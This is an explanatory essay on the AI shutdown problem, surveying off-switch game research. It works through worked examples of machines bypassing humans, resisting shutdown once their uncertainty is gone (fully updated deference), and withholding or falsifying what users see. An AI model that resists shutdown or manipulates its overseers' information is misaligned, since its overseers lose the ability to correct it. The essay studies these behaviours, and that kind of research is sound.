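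But learning the priority from examples is risky. If the data don't record whether the human had asked for shutdown, the machine learns that she always wants it on or always wants it off, depending on which was more common. Benavoli and his co-authors therefore suggest building the priority in and learning only the rest, though they leave open how to do it.

Strict priorities can also paralyse a machine. One that ranked "do not kill" above every task might refuse to drive, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They answer that a shutdown instruction is much clearer than most moral rules, and that people can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. That seems right for a travel machine but less so for one running a power grid, where nobody may be able to take over quickly.

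### Machines that want to be switched off

Simon Goldstein, who wrote about AI rights with Salib, proposed a more radical design with the philosopher Pamela Robinson. Their paper *Shutdown-Seeking AI* describes machines whose only final goal is to shut down. People would get useful work from such a machine by making shutdown the reward for finishing a task. If the machine found a way past its safeguards, it would switch itself off instead of taking over, and the unexpected shutdown would warn its developers that it had become dangerously capable.

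Soares and his co-authors had already raised the obvious objection that the machine may provoke people into pressing the switch. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. A machine that can easily switch itself off has little need to threaten anyone. But it also has little need to do its work, so people would have to keep the switch out of its reach until it had finished.

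Thorstad is less worried about machines that encourage people to shut them down. In his version of the problem, he drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because a machine about to cause a catastrophe perhaps ought to ask someone to stop it.

### Whether deference should depend on the machine's opinion of the human

Thorstad questions whether designers need to build in acceptance. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Similarly, a machine might prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. A request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game. A machine that respects people's wishes would also prefer not to ignore a request, so it would not meet Thornley's condition that it be indifferent to tampering.

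Hudson shares the objection that the off-switch game assumes a machine that already wants what is good for the human. Thornley argues that designers could train a machine not to tamper with its switch in the ways they had thought of, but couldn't be confident that it would avoid other ways. Thorstad thinks this standard is too high, because a machine can fall well short of doing everything people want and still care enough to stop when someone urgently warns it of a catastrophe.

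They also differ on what a machine should do when it thinks the human is wrong. A machine that shares the human's payoffs defers only as long as it expects her decision to help, and arguably a good assistant should ignore an off switch pressed by accident. A machine with Nayebi's priorities defers no matter how unreliable she is.

The travel machine was certain the trip was worth +10. If it was right, making it wait lowered the woman's average payoff by 0.5, because she stops the trip by mistake 5% of the time. If it was wrong and the trip was worth −8, making it wait raised her average payoff by 7.6. She therefore does better with built-in waiting if machines this confident are wrong more than about 6% of the time. If she made the wrong choice half the time, that threshold would be about 56%. The machine can't make this comparison for her because it assigns zero probability to being wrong,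 so its designers have to make it in advance, from what they know about how often people and machines make mistakes.

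## Is the human's judgement good enough to defer to?

If a machine shares its user's payoffs, whether it respects the switch depends on how reliable it takes her to be.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and a toddler would be unlikely to understand a fault in its driving or respond to it sensibly, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. They add that the argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the problem is the toddler's limited reasoning.

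Most users fall somewhere between a toddler and a human who always decides rationally, which is the case Theorem 1 covers.

### A human who sometimes chooses wrongly

A noisily rational human usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake. In the off-switch game, she lets an action worth U to her go ahead with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone she is. When β is close to 0 she makes almost no mistakes, and as β grows her decisions come to resemble coin tosses.

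For the travel machine, booking at once is still worth 2.8 on average, but the value of waiting now depends on β.

| β | She allows a trip that suits her | She allows a trip that does not | Value of waiting | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no mistakes) | 100% | 0% | 6 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 88% | 17% | 4.75 | 1.95 |
| 20 | 62% | 40% | 2.45 | −0.35 |
| Unlimited (coin tosses) | 50% | 50% | 1.4 | −1.4 |

The machine waits at β = 5 and bypasses her at β = 20. It switches at a β of about 14.8, where she would get roughly one trip in three wrong. It defers to her despite such a high error rate because its own information about the trip is so poor.

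The same woman can be reliable enough for large decisions but not for small ones. If the trip were worth +100 or −80 instead, and β were still 20, she would allow 99% of the good trips and only 2% of the bad ones. Waiting would be worth about 59 and booking at once 28, so the machine would wait. If people really behave like this, a machine that shares their payoffs will override them mainly on minor matters.

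That reassuring result depends on her making fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. If she misjudged 40% of trips regardless of the stakes, waiting for her decision on the larger trip would be worth only 23.2, and the machine would book at once. High-stakes decisions are often unfamiliar or rushed, so it isn't safe to assume that people make fewer mistakes on them.

### How much error a machine will tolerate

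Theorem 2 of the off-switch paper gives the incentive to defer when the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

C is the event that the human overrides what the machine would have done without her. She does this by pressing the switch if μ is positive and by letting the action go ahead if μ is negative. The product |μ| Pr(C) is what the machine's expected loss would be if these overrides came at random.

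The other product, σ² E[π′(U)], is what the machine gains because her corrections depend on the action's value to her, U. π′(U) is the slope of π, or how quickly she becomes more willing to allow an action as U rises. The machine averages this slope over its beliefs about U and multiplies the average by their variance, σ². It therefore gains most from waiting when it is very unsure of U and her decisions follow U closely. Someone who presses the switch almost every time has a slope close to 0 and gives the machine almost no information.

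A bell curve with the same mean and variance as the trip has μ = 2.8 and σ² = 77.76. At β = 5, the gain is about 2.46 and the loss 1.15, so Δ is about 1.3. At β = 20, the gain falls to 0.92 and the loss rises to 1.31, so Δ is about −0.4. She corrects the machine about as often in both cases (41% of the time at β = 5 and 47% at β = 20), but at β = 20 she is worse at picking the trips that need correcting.

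Applying Theorem 2 means working out two averages. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, whose main subject is games with several machines, proved a much simpler rule for the same assumptions. The machine defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

For the trip, the limit is about 7.8 at β = 5 and 1.9 at β = 20. The mean of 2.8 is below the first limit but above the second, so the machine waits only at β = 5. Under the rule, the machine's choice changes at β = 13.9, close to the 14.8 for the original trip with its two possible values.

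Agrawal and colleagues prove this by writing Δ as an average over the bell curve and rearranging it, which moves the centre of the curve down by σ²/(2β). The function left inside the average has a value at −U that is the negative of its value at U. If the centre has moved to 0, the two halves cancel and the machine is indifferent. If the centre is still above 0, the machine does better to act. They also show that a mean of −2.8 gives the same Δ as a mean of +2.8, although at −2.8 a machine that doesn't defer would switch itself off instead of booking.

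Under this rule, the machine's own confidence strongly affects whether it defers. Doubling σ quadruples the limit on |μ|, while doubling β only halves it. Suppose the self-driving car values finishing the journey at 10 on average, with a standard deviation σ of 3. It would defer only to a passenger with a β of 0.45 or less. Such a passenger would have less than a 10% chance of wrongly stopping a journey worth 1.

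### What extra uncertainty costs

Designers can make a machine easier to stop by increasing its uncertainty. At β = 20, the travel machine would wait if σ were 10.6 instead of 8.8, so they would need to exaggerate its uncertainty by only a fifth. But if its original beliefs were accurate, the woman would lose about 0.4 per trip, because her mistakes would do more harm than her corrections would prevent.

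Because of this trade-off, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that designers represent a machine's real uncertainty accurately. This is good advice for a designer who knows how much uncertainty is justified. A designer who doesn't might reasonably accept the small loss of 0.4 on each trip as insurance, since the machine will still wait for her if it turns out to have been too confident.

### Mistakes of any pattern

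In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) drop the assumptions that beliefs follow a bell curve and that people's mistakes follow the formula for π, since neither may hold in reality. They also point out that game theory deals with rational players, so a human who makes errors doesn't fit it.

They therefore replace her with a rational player whose payoffs are uncertain. If she chooses correctly with probability p, they treat her as having her real payoffs with probability p and the exact reverse otherwise. A woman who mistakenly allows a bad trip is treated as if she wanted one. The machine doesn't know whether the action is good or bad, or whether her payoffs are real or reversed, so it could be in any of four games. The two players have no conflict when her payoffs are real, but the game is zero-sum when they are reversed, so a mistaken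 user has the same effect on the machine as an opponent would.

Wängberg and colleagues show that five numbers determine what the machine should do:

- the probability that the action is good
- its average value if it is good
- its average value if it is bad
- the probability that she chooses correctly when it is good
- the probability that she chooses correctly when it is bad.

Suppose the woman allows a good trip with probability g and stops a bad one with probability b. Waiting is then worth 6g − 3.2(1 − b). Waiting is better than booking at once when 3.2b > 6(1 − g), that is, when the harm she prevents is greater than the benefit she blocks.

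The kind of mistake therefore matters as well as the number. If the traveller allows every good trip and half the bad ones, waiting is worth 4.4. If she stops every bad trip and half the good ones, waiting is worth only 3, and if she stopped slightly more of the good trips, the machine would bypass her. It would never bypass someone who allowed every good trip, even if she caught only one bad trip in a hundred. A machine with shared payoffs has reason to bypass the human only if she interrupts it needlessly. *Human Control* (2023) reaches a similar condition in a more general model. It lists assumptions under which an assistance-game machine shuts down whenever a vigilant human would ask it to, and one of them is that the human never requests shutdown unnecessarily.

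### Whether a machine should always obey

Bypassing an error-prone human may not be a fault if it leaves her better off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should give way to its owner if she takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child turn on manual driving by accident.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" models an assistance game in which a person gives a robot an order in each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that the best possible robot does at least as well in expectation as one that always obeys, and that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational.

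A robot can do better by using its own judgement than by always obeying because it can combine evidence from many orders. It learns little from one mistaken order, but after hundreds of orders it may know the human's preferences well enough to recognise a mistake. The more mistakes the human makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by using its own judgement, though it takes longer to learn because the orders are poorer evidence of what she wants.

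As the robot learns, it obeys less. In the long run it follows an order only when the order is the best one the human could have given. This is fine for a coffee order but worrying for an off switch, because the robot will be most willing to ignore the human when it is most confident. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether ignoring a shutdown command in this way is a feature or a bug.

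### When the machine's own model is wrong

Ryan Carey makes the case for calling it a bug in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). The paper examines machines that learn people's preferences but contain a programming error (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning).

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which of the two the risky action is worth. There is a 10% chance that someone has made a sign error in the robot's reward function, so that it expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever she tells it, because both values are greater than 1. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. In the remaining cases she gains at most 2, so she would do better without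 the robot.

Giving her a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure that the risky action is worth at least 2. Shutting down is worth 0, so it ignores her. The travel machine would behave similarly if a sign error turned the −8 into +8. It would count no trip as bad, so it would treat all her objections as mistakes.

Carey then has the designers hard-code the robot to stop when told to. The human can now order the safe action, then tell the robot to shut down if it takes the risky one. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. The shutdown command works even on a faulty robot because the response to it doesn't depend on the part of the program that contains the error.

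The result only partly supports hard-coding. If the faulty robot can take a route on which the command has no effect, it will, and she loses 50 again. Carey also tries compensating the robot for shutdown, as in utility indifference. This works if avoiding the command slightly lowers the robot's utility, but fails if it slightly raises it.

Carey's main point is that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has gone wrong. Theorem 1 and similar results assume that the machine has correct beliefs about the possible rewards, so they don't cover many of those cases. To be safe in this way, a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would require reasoning about every possible world and set of values, a task far beyond any computer. Carey would prefer safety to depend on one small module that engineers can check.

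Carey's 10% chance of a sign error is arbitrary, and most errors would be less severe. But the example needs only one serious error that the machine can't represent. Any large program could easily contain one, and I know of no reason to think that value-learning systems would be an exception.

### Information a machine may not want or trust

Even a machine with no programming errors might not defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons.

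The case for deferring treats the human's decision as free information. Such information is guaranteed not to hurt a machine only if the machine maximises its expected payoff and is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly. Neth doubts both assumptions. Exact revision takes so much computation that a real machine will have to approximate it, and a machine that gives any probability to revising its beliefs wrongly will sometimes do better by refusing information. Designers might also want a machine to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do. Such a machine can prefer not to ask, because an answer might mislead it. These arguments show that there are exceptions to the case for deferring, but they don't show that the exceptions are common.

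Neth's other, more serious argument is about misleading answers. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her lies between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking her first has an expected value of 40.5 if she always answers correctly. But if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer might be misleading because of a poor connection, a lie, or self-deception about what she likes.

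The limit is so low mainly because Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. In a version Neth takes from Russell, the hotel's value lies between −40 and 60 and Rob is only 60% sure, and the same calculation gives a limit of about 31%. In the trip example, a travel machine that is 60% sure the trip suits the woman will wait if she gets fewer than 35% of trips wrong, but one that is 99% sure will wait only if she gets fewer than 0.8% wrong.

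The hotel example also shows that deferring is different from learning, because a machine can be willing to hear objections and still ignore all of them. Suppose 2% of Alice's answers are misleading. Deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40, because Rob has to do what she says even when her answer is misleading. Listening to her and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book the hotel whatever she said.

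Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore Alice if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down the correct reward. If Rob's behaviour depends on its initial beliefs about Alice, designers have to get those right instead, which is probably just as hard. In an example Neth takes from Russell, a confident machine might carry out a plan to stop climate change without asking, even though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange.

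### Machines that learn from choices

Most of these models give the machine a belief about U. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) has the machine learn that belief from a person's choices. Benavoli and colleagues also criticise Wängberg and colleagues for treating an irrational human as someone who minimises her own payoff. That is an odd picture of a person, though the arithmetic still works when she has only two options.

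In one example, a cook compares pairs of risotto recipes that differ only in how much butter they contain, preferring 6.5 units to 3.5, for instance. She finds it hard to tell similar recipes apart, so some of her answers are wrong. The robot uses her answers to estimate how much she likes each amount. It must then decide whether to make a new recipe at once, stick with her best existing one, or let her choose.

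Benavoli and colleagues confirm that, in this setting too, the robot defers to an error-prone cook only if it is uncertain enough about her tastes. They simulated 1,000 sets of tastes, each with 30 error-prone comparisons. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty sometimes deferred. A robot that used only its best estimate of her tastes never did, even though it had seen the same comparisons as the others.

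They conclude that designers should avoid models such as neural networks that provide no measure of uncertainty. The evidence supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that a machine shouldn't treat its best estimate as certain. Designers can build neural networks that also estimate their uncertainty.

Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for each message. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a rational cook, because it would be penalised for asking about something it thinks it knows. When β is 5, the travel machine would ask only if the penalty were below 1.95. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise a machine for asking.

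### How proponents reply

Milli and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. They recommend erring toward models that are too complex, so that mistakes in the model make a robot more obedient.

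They also propose a test. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their experiment. For each order, it works out whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it received. A robot that picks the preferences that best fit the human's orders should nearly always obey a first order, because some set of preferences will usually explain it. If the robot often finds that it would have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than one without it when the model was missing features, and equally well when the model was complete.

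Carey answers that a test for some kinds of error leaves the machine unresponsive to correction when it has other kinds. That seems right, because a fault that affects only rare situations would be unlikely to show up in ten ordinary orders.

However, the disagreement is narrower than it looks. It is mainly about whether a machine should ever be allowed to ignore a shutdown command, and what evidence would be enough. Milli and colleagues want machines to decide intelligently in the long term when to follow orders, but say they should err on the side of obedience for now. The trial period is a built-in rule that makes the robot obey regardless of what it believes. Carey's hard-coded robot also learns what people want and acts on it until someone tells it to stop.

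### What would settle it

Much of this evidence can be collected. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a shop employee deciding whether to refund a customer for a product that may be faulty. The shop could ask for a sample of the products back after employees had decided, and count how often they refused an honest claim or paid a false one. Those counts are two of the five numbers in Wängberg and colleagues' model. Comparing cheap products with expensive ones would show whether employees make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as the noisily rational model assumes.

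The shop would need to check the machine in the same way. Suppose a travel machine is 99% sure that each trip it proposes suits the woman, but only 90% of them do, and she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. Because the machine is overconfident, it will defer to her only if she errs less than 1% of the time, so it bypasses her. Yet her judgement is good enough to defer to, since she would be better off by about 0.3 per trip if the machine waited for her decision.

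The answer also depends on the task. Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may vary with them. Records of refunds or bookings could justify letting a machine overrule obvious slips in that kind of work, but they would provide little evidence about a decision like the orange sky, which people might face only once and could not reverse. For such decisions, waiting for a person who sometimes errs is easier to justify, because they can usually restart a machine they stopped by mistake.

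## What if the machine knows things the human does not?

A person who reasons well can still decide wrongly if she lacks a fact that the machine has. Theorem 1 shows that a machine with shared payoffs never loses by deferring to a rational human, but its proof assumes that she knows U and so allows an action exactly when it is good for her. If U also depends on something only the machine knows, such as an airline strike announced an hour ago, she can only compare her own estimate of U with 0, and her decision may be worse than the one the machine would make alone.

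The assumption is reasonable when the only open question is what she likes, but much less so for powerful machines, which may have more sensors than their operators and compute faster. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, point out that AI assistants already search the web and give the user only a summary. One model available at the time could take in roughly 100,000 lines of code at once, far more than a person could check before approving an action.

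### The partially observable off-switch game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, extends the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to players who may each know only part of the truth.

1. Chance draws a state, which includes everything that affects the payoff, such as the human's preferences.
2. The human and the machine each receive a private observation, which may reveal part of the state.
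3. The machine bypasses the human, defers to her or switches itself off, as in the original game.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

Both players know the rules and the probabilities, and there is no penalty for asking. An optimal policy pair is a policy for the human and a policy for the machine, each based on that player's own observations, that together give the highest expected payoff. This standard is demanding because the players have to arrive at the best pair together.

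### The file-deletion game

In their main example, a woman wants a machine to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has either legacy code that works only on version 1.0 or modern code that works only on version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Both players get the following payoffs if the machine runs the code, and 0 if it doesn't.

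| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, whereas legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the machine always defers, the woman must decide without knowing which code it wants to run. On version 1.0, running the code has a payoff of +3 or −5, which averages −1, so she stops the machine and gets 0. On version 2.0, the payoff is −1 or +5, which averages 2, so she lets the code run. The expected payoff over the four cases is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

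Now suppose the machine runs legacy code at once and defers when the code is modern. She still stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, but with better reason, because she can infer from the machine's deferral that the code is modern. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues find that this is the only optimal policy pair.

With legacy code, the machine's expected payoff is 1 if it runs the code and −0.5 if it defers, so its incentive to defer, Δ, is −1.5. The human would always decide wrongly, stopping the code on the computer where it works and allowing it on the one where it fails. With modern code, Δ is +2.5. Shared payoffs and a perfectly rational human therefore don't guarantee that a machine will defer, since here it does better half the time by bypassing her.

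### When one player has nothing to add

If the machine's observation adds nothing to what the human already knows about the state, there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine always defers. The original off-switch game is an example. In the file-deletion game, a woman who could also see the type of code would allow the code only when it matched her computer, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

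If the human knows nothing that the machine doesn't, there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine never defers. For example, a machine that could read the version number would run matching code itself and also get a payoff of 2. Both results hold even if neither player knows the whole state, because the better-informed player can always work out what the other would have done.

The second result applies to the travel machine that could read its user's diary and so had no reason to prefer waiting for her. The first result shows only that the machine loses nothing by deferring, so another optimal policy pair may exist in which it doesn't defer.

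### How better information can reduce deference

These two results suggest that a machine should defer more as the human learns more, or as the machine learns less. Garber and colleagues found counterexamples to both ideas.

In a variant of the file-deletion game, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the machine's code is type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
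|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the woman sees only the first digit of the version number. If it is 1, running the code is worth −0.75 on average, so she stops it. If it is 2, she lets the code run. The machine always defers, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If she can see the full number, she also allows the code on version 1.1, because the payoffs of −2 and +3 average 0.5. That decision is right for type B, but with type A code she now blocks the gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allows the loss of 2 on version 1.1. The machine therefore runs type A code at once and defers to her only with type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, although the machine asks her only half as often.

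In the other counterexample, a machine offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code but sometimes introduces new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and she knows which she is. The machine sees whether the code has few, some or many bugs, which are also equally likely.

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

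The machine fixes the code at once when there are many bugs, since both kinds of programmer benefit. Otherwise it defers to the programmer, and only novices accept the fix. The expected payoff is 11/6. If the machine can't tell "some" bugs from "many", fixing the code in those cases is worth 0.5 on average even to an expert, so the machine does it at once in both and defers only when there are few bugs. The less informed machine therefore bypasses the programmer twice as often, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3.

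Giving either player better information never lowers the expected payoff of an optimal policy pair. The players can choose more selectively when the action goes ahead, but the best selection may require the machine to defer more or less often. Designers therefore can't judge how well a machine serves people simply by how often it defers.

The guarantee about payoffs also depends on the human understanding what the machine's question implies. Garber and colleagues consider a human who ignores that implication and decides only from her own observation. Both counterexamples still hold, and in another game learning more lowers her payoff. An action is worth +1 in one situation, either +2 or −3 in a second, and −4 in a third. Only the machine can predict the −3. If she can recognise only the third situation, she allows the action in the other two, the machine switches itself off whenever it predicts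 the −3, and the expected payoff is 1/2. If she can tell all three apart, she refuses in the second situation, and the expected payoff falls to 1/3. With a human like this, a machine that shares her payoffs can have a reason to keep her less informed.

### Adding a few messages

One remedy is to let the machine tell the human what it has observed. If it can report its whole observation, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always defers. In the file-deletion game, it only has to report "legacy" or "modern". Always deferring then has an expected payoff of 2 instead of 1, which is better than the 7/4 from bypassing the human.

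A more limited channel can have the opposite effect. The table below adapts an example from Garber and colleagues. The machine sees the type of code, the human sees the type of computer, and all twelve combinations are equally likely.

| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Computer 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| Computer 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| Computer 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

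Without messages, the machine does best by always deferring. She allows the code only on computer 4, for an expected payoff of 5. If it can send one of two messages, it does best to use them to distinguish code 1 from code 2, where a mistake is expensive, and to run code 3 without asking. This yields about 6.58, compared with 6.5 if it always defers. With three messages, it can identify every type of code, and always deferring is best again, at about 6.92. (In the original payoffs, always deferring ties for best with two messages. The table rescales them and raises one slightly to break the tie.)

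The human's messages also affect how often the machine defers. In another of their examples, it defers 40% of the time when she can send it one of two messages, but only 20% of the time when she can send none. Yet if she can tell it everything she knows, it never needs to defer. A designer therefore can't assume that adding or removing a communication channel will make a machine easier to stop, unless the machine can use that channel to report everything relevant.

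### Controlling what the human sees

A machine can also influence the human's decision by changing what she sees. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if it leaves her with less information than another action with the same effect on the world. They found three reasons a machine that shares her payoffs might take such an action.

A machine that withholds information may be trying to pass on something it knows. Suppose a woman asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the machine knows which ones are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, it does best to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She then picks a version that works, even if she doesn't know the list is incomplete. If she knows how the machine filters the list, she learns more from the short list than from the full one.

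The machine may give the human false information to learn what she wants. In another example, she chooses between two computers for a job, and the machine will later have to choose for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around a graphics chip, but neither of these is. The machine falsely labels one as having that design and learns her preference from her choice. This is deception in the ordinary sense unless she knows that the machine does it. The machine doesn't need to do this if she can tell it her preference.

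The machine may also withhold information to prevent a mistake. Suppose a woman has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual lists the exact values, while a short summary shows only which setting is better. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she chooses correctly about 87% of the time with the manual and 98% with the summary, because she errs more often when she knows that little is at stake. The summary raises her average payoff only from 3.86 to 3.93, since most of the extra mistakes with the manual happen when the right setting is worth only 1.

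Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products. She saw one attribute of each product. The machine saw a different attribute of some of them and could hide products from her. When it had no private information, each product it hid lowered her average payoff. The more it saw, the more products it was best to hide. When she chose almost at random, it was best to hide four of the five, which left her no real choice.

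Shared payoffs can also give a machine a reason to keep the human informed. In one example, a machine installs software on a remote computer where someone has turned off error messages. The machine turns them back on so the human can see whether the installation worked before she relies on it. If the machine has no private information, there is always an optimal policy pair in which it never interferes with what the human sees.

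These results matter for interruption because a machine that shares the human's payoffs may still have a reason to withhold facts that bear on whether she presses the switch. Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" instead of "deception" because a human who knows the machine's policy can take it into account and still form accurate probabilities, though few users know an AI system's policy that well.

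### Safety failure or correct help?

The machine in the file-deletion game is hard to call unsafe, since bypassing the woman gets her the highest expected payoff available. Garber and colleagues reply that designers should understand when machines avoid shutdown, whether or not that is desirable. They add that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants. For example, the woman may value making the decision herself. If that were worth more than 1.5 to her each time, she would be better off with a machine that always deferred.

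Bypassing her is also no longer better than deferring to her if the machine can tell her which code it has. Emmons and colleagues caution that explanations take time and that people and machines may misunderstand each other, so the machine will sometimes be unable to convey what it knows.

A more serious problem is that she can't easily tell this machine from one whose payoffs are opposed to hers. Suppose an opposed machine knows both the version and the type of code, and runs code at once whenever it will do harm. On a version 2.0 computer, both machines would run legacy code without asking, and both runs would fail. She would see the same thing in each case, even though the helpful machine took a good risk that turned out badly and the opposed one intended the failure. On version 1.0 their behaviour differs, but she learns this only when the opposed machine crashes her computer. Either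 machine could claim to have known something she didn't, and she can't check the claim because she lacks that information.

She could require approval for every run. If she kept stopping code on version 1.0 and allowing it on version 2.0, this rule would lower her average payoff by 0.75 with the helpful machine and raise it by 1.25 with the opposed one. She would therefore benefit from the rule if she put the probability that the machine was opposed above 37.5%. As with the travel machine, the threshold would be lower if the possible harm were greater. So it can be right for her to forbid bypassing when she doesn't know the machine's payoffs, even if bypassing would be the correct way to help for a machine whose payoffs she knew.

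### Testing whether people need the machine to bypass them

Garber and colleagues leave open how often situations like their examples occur in practice. An organisation could find out for a particular kind of work by running a trial in which the machine defers to the user on every proposal. It would record what the machine knew, what the machine would have done alone and what the user decided. Reviewers with all the facts could then judge both decisions. If the users' decisions were rarely worse than the machine's, there would be little reason to let the machine bypass users.

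If they were often worse, the organisation could repeat the trial with the machine stating the relevant facts each time it asked. Only a gap that remained would support bypassing the human. The reviewers would need records that the machine couldn't alter or select. Even then, an opposed machine might behave well until the trial was over.

Researchers could also test whether people draw the inference that the optimal policy pairs rely on. They could have volunteers play the file-deletion game, tell them that the machine asks only about modern code, and see whether they use that fact when the payoffs make it matter. If most people ignore it, the results for a human who decides only from her own observation would be the better guide, and giving such a human more information could sometimes leave her worse off.

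## Repeated play, costly oversight and several machines

In the off-switch game, one machine makes one decision, and asking the human has no downside. A travel machine that works for someone for years will learn from her earlier answers, take up her time with questions and perhaps share its work with other machines. All of this can change its incentive to defer.

### A machine that runs out of things to learn

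Suppose the machine can book the same trip every month for a year. The trip is worth either +10 to the woman every time or −8 every time, with the usual probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the machine books every month without asking, the expected total is 12 × 2.8 = 33.6. If it asks in the first month and follows her answer from then on, the expected total is 12 × 6 = 72. Repetition gives the machine a much stronger reason to ask once, because one answer guides twelve decisions.

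From the second month on, the machine already knows what she will say, so its incentive to defer, Δ, falls to 0. If each question lowers her utility by 0.1 through lost time and annoyance, Δ is −0.1 and the machine stops asking. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, in which a machine that defers only because it has something to learn stops deferring once it has learned it.

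This does no harm if the machine has learned correctly and nothing changes. If her circumstances can change, the machine has a reason to keep asking. With a 5% chance each month that a trip she used to like no longer suits her, Δ is 0.05 × 8 − 0.1 = 0.3. The objection is much more serious for a machine that has learned the wrong thing.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one example, a machine thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and someone reaches for the off switch. The machine concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and considers the other two possibilities equally likely.

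If it picks one of them, it has an even chance of being right, so it expects 50% of the best possible result. Making half of each also gives it 50%. If it thinks people would achieve 60% without it, letting them switch it off is better than guessing. This is the usual argument for deference under uncertainty. But the machine can expect nearly 100% if it stays on, finds out which theory is right and then acts on it. Shutdown would prevent that, so it has a reason to resist before it has learned anything more.

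This resistance benefits people if they want red paperclips or yellow staples. If they want neither, the machine will resist shutdown and end up confidently pursuing something they don't want.

### Whether the objection succeeds

Russell's main reply is that a properly designed machine would never rule out what people actually want. In comments that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says the paperclip machine becomes certain of something terrible only because its designers gave every other possibility a probability of zero. A machine with broader initial beliefs would act cautiously and ask permission while it was unsure.

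Yudkowsky answers that a machine can stop learning while it is still uncertain, once it no longer expects more evidence to be worth collecting. It then averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts on the average, as the travel machine did when it could only book or switch itself off. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule people currently know how to write down.

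Russell also points out that staying on to observe is an action. The machine could propose it and let people decide, and it would prefer to do so unless it was already sure of their answer. This reply works only if the machine's initial beliefs allow for the possibility that it should not be running, for instance because its presence might do harm. A person who switches it off then gives it evidence that staying on was a bad idea. A machine that starts out certain it should be running will treat being switched off as a mistake.

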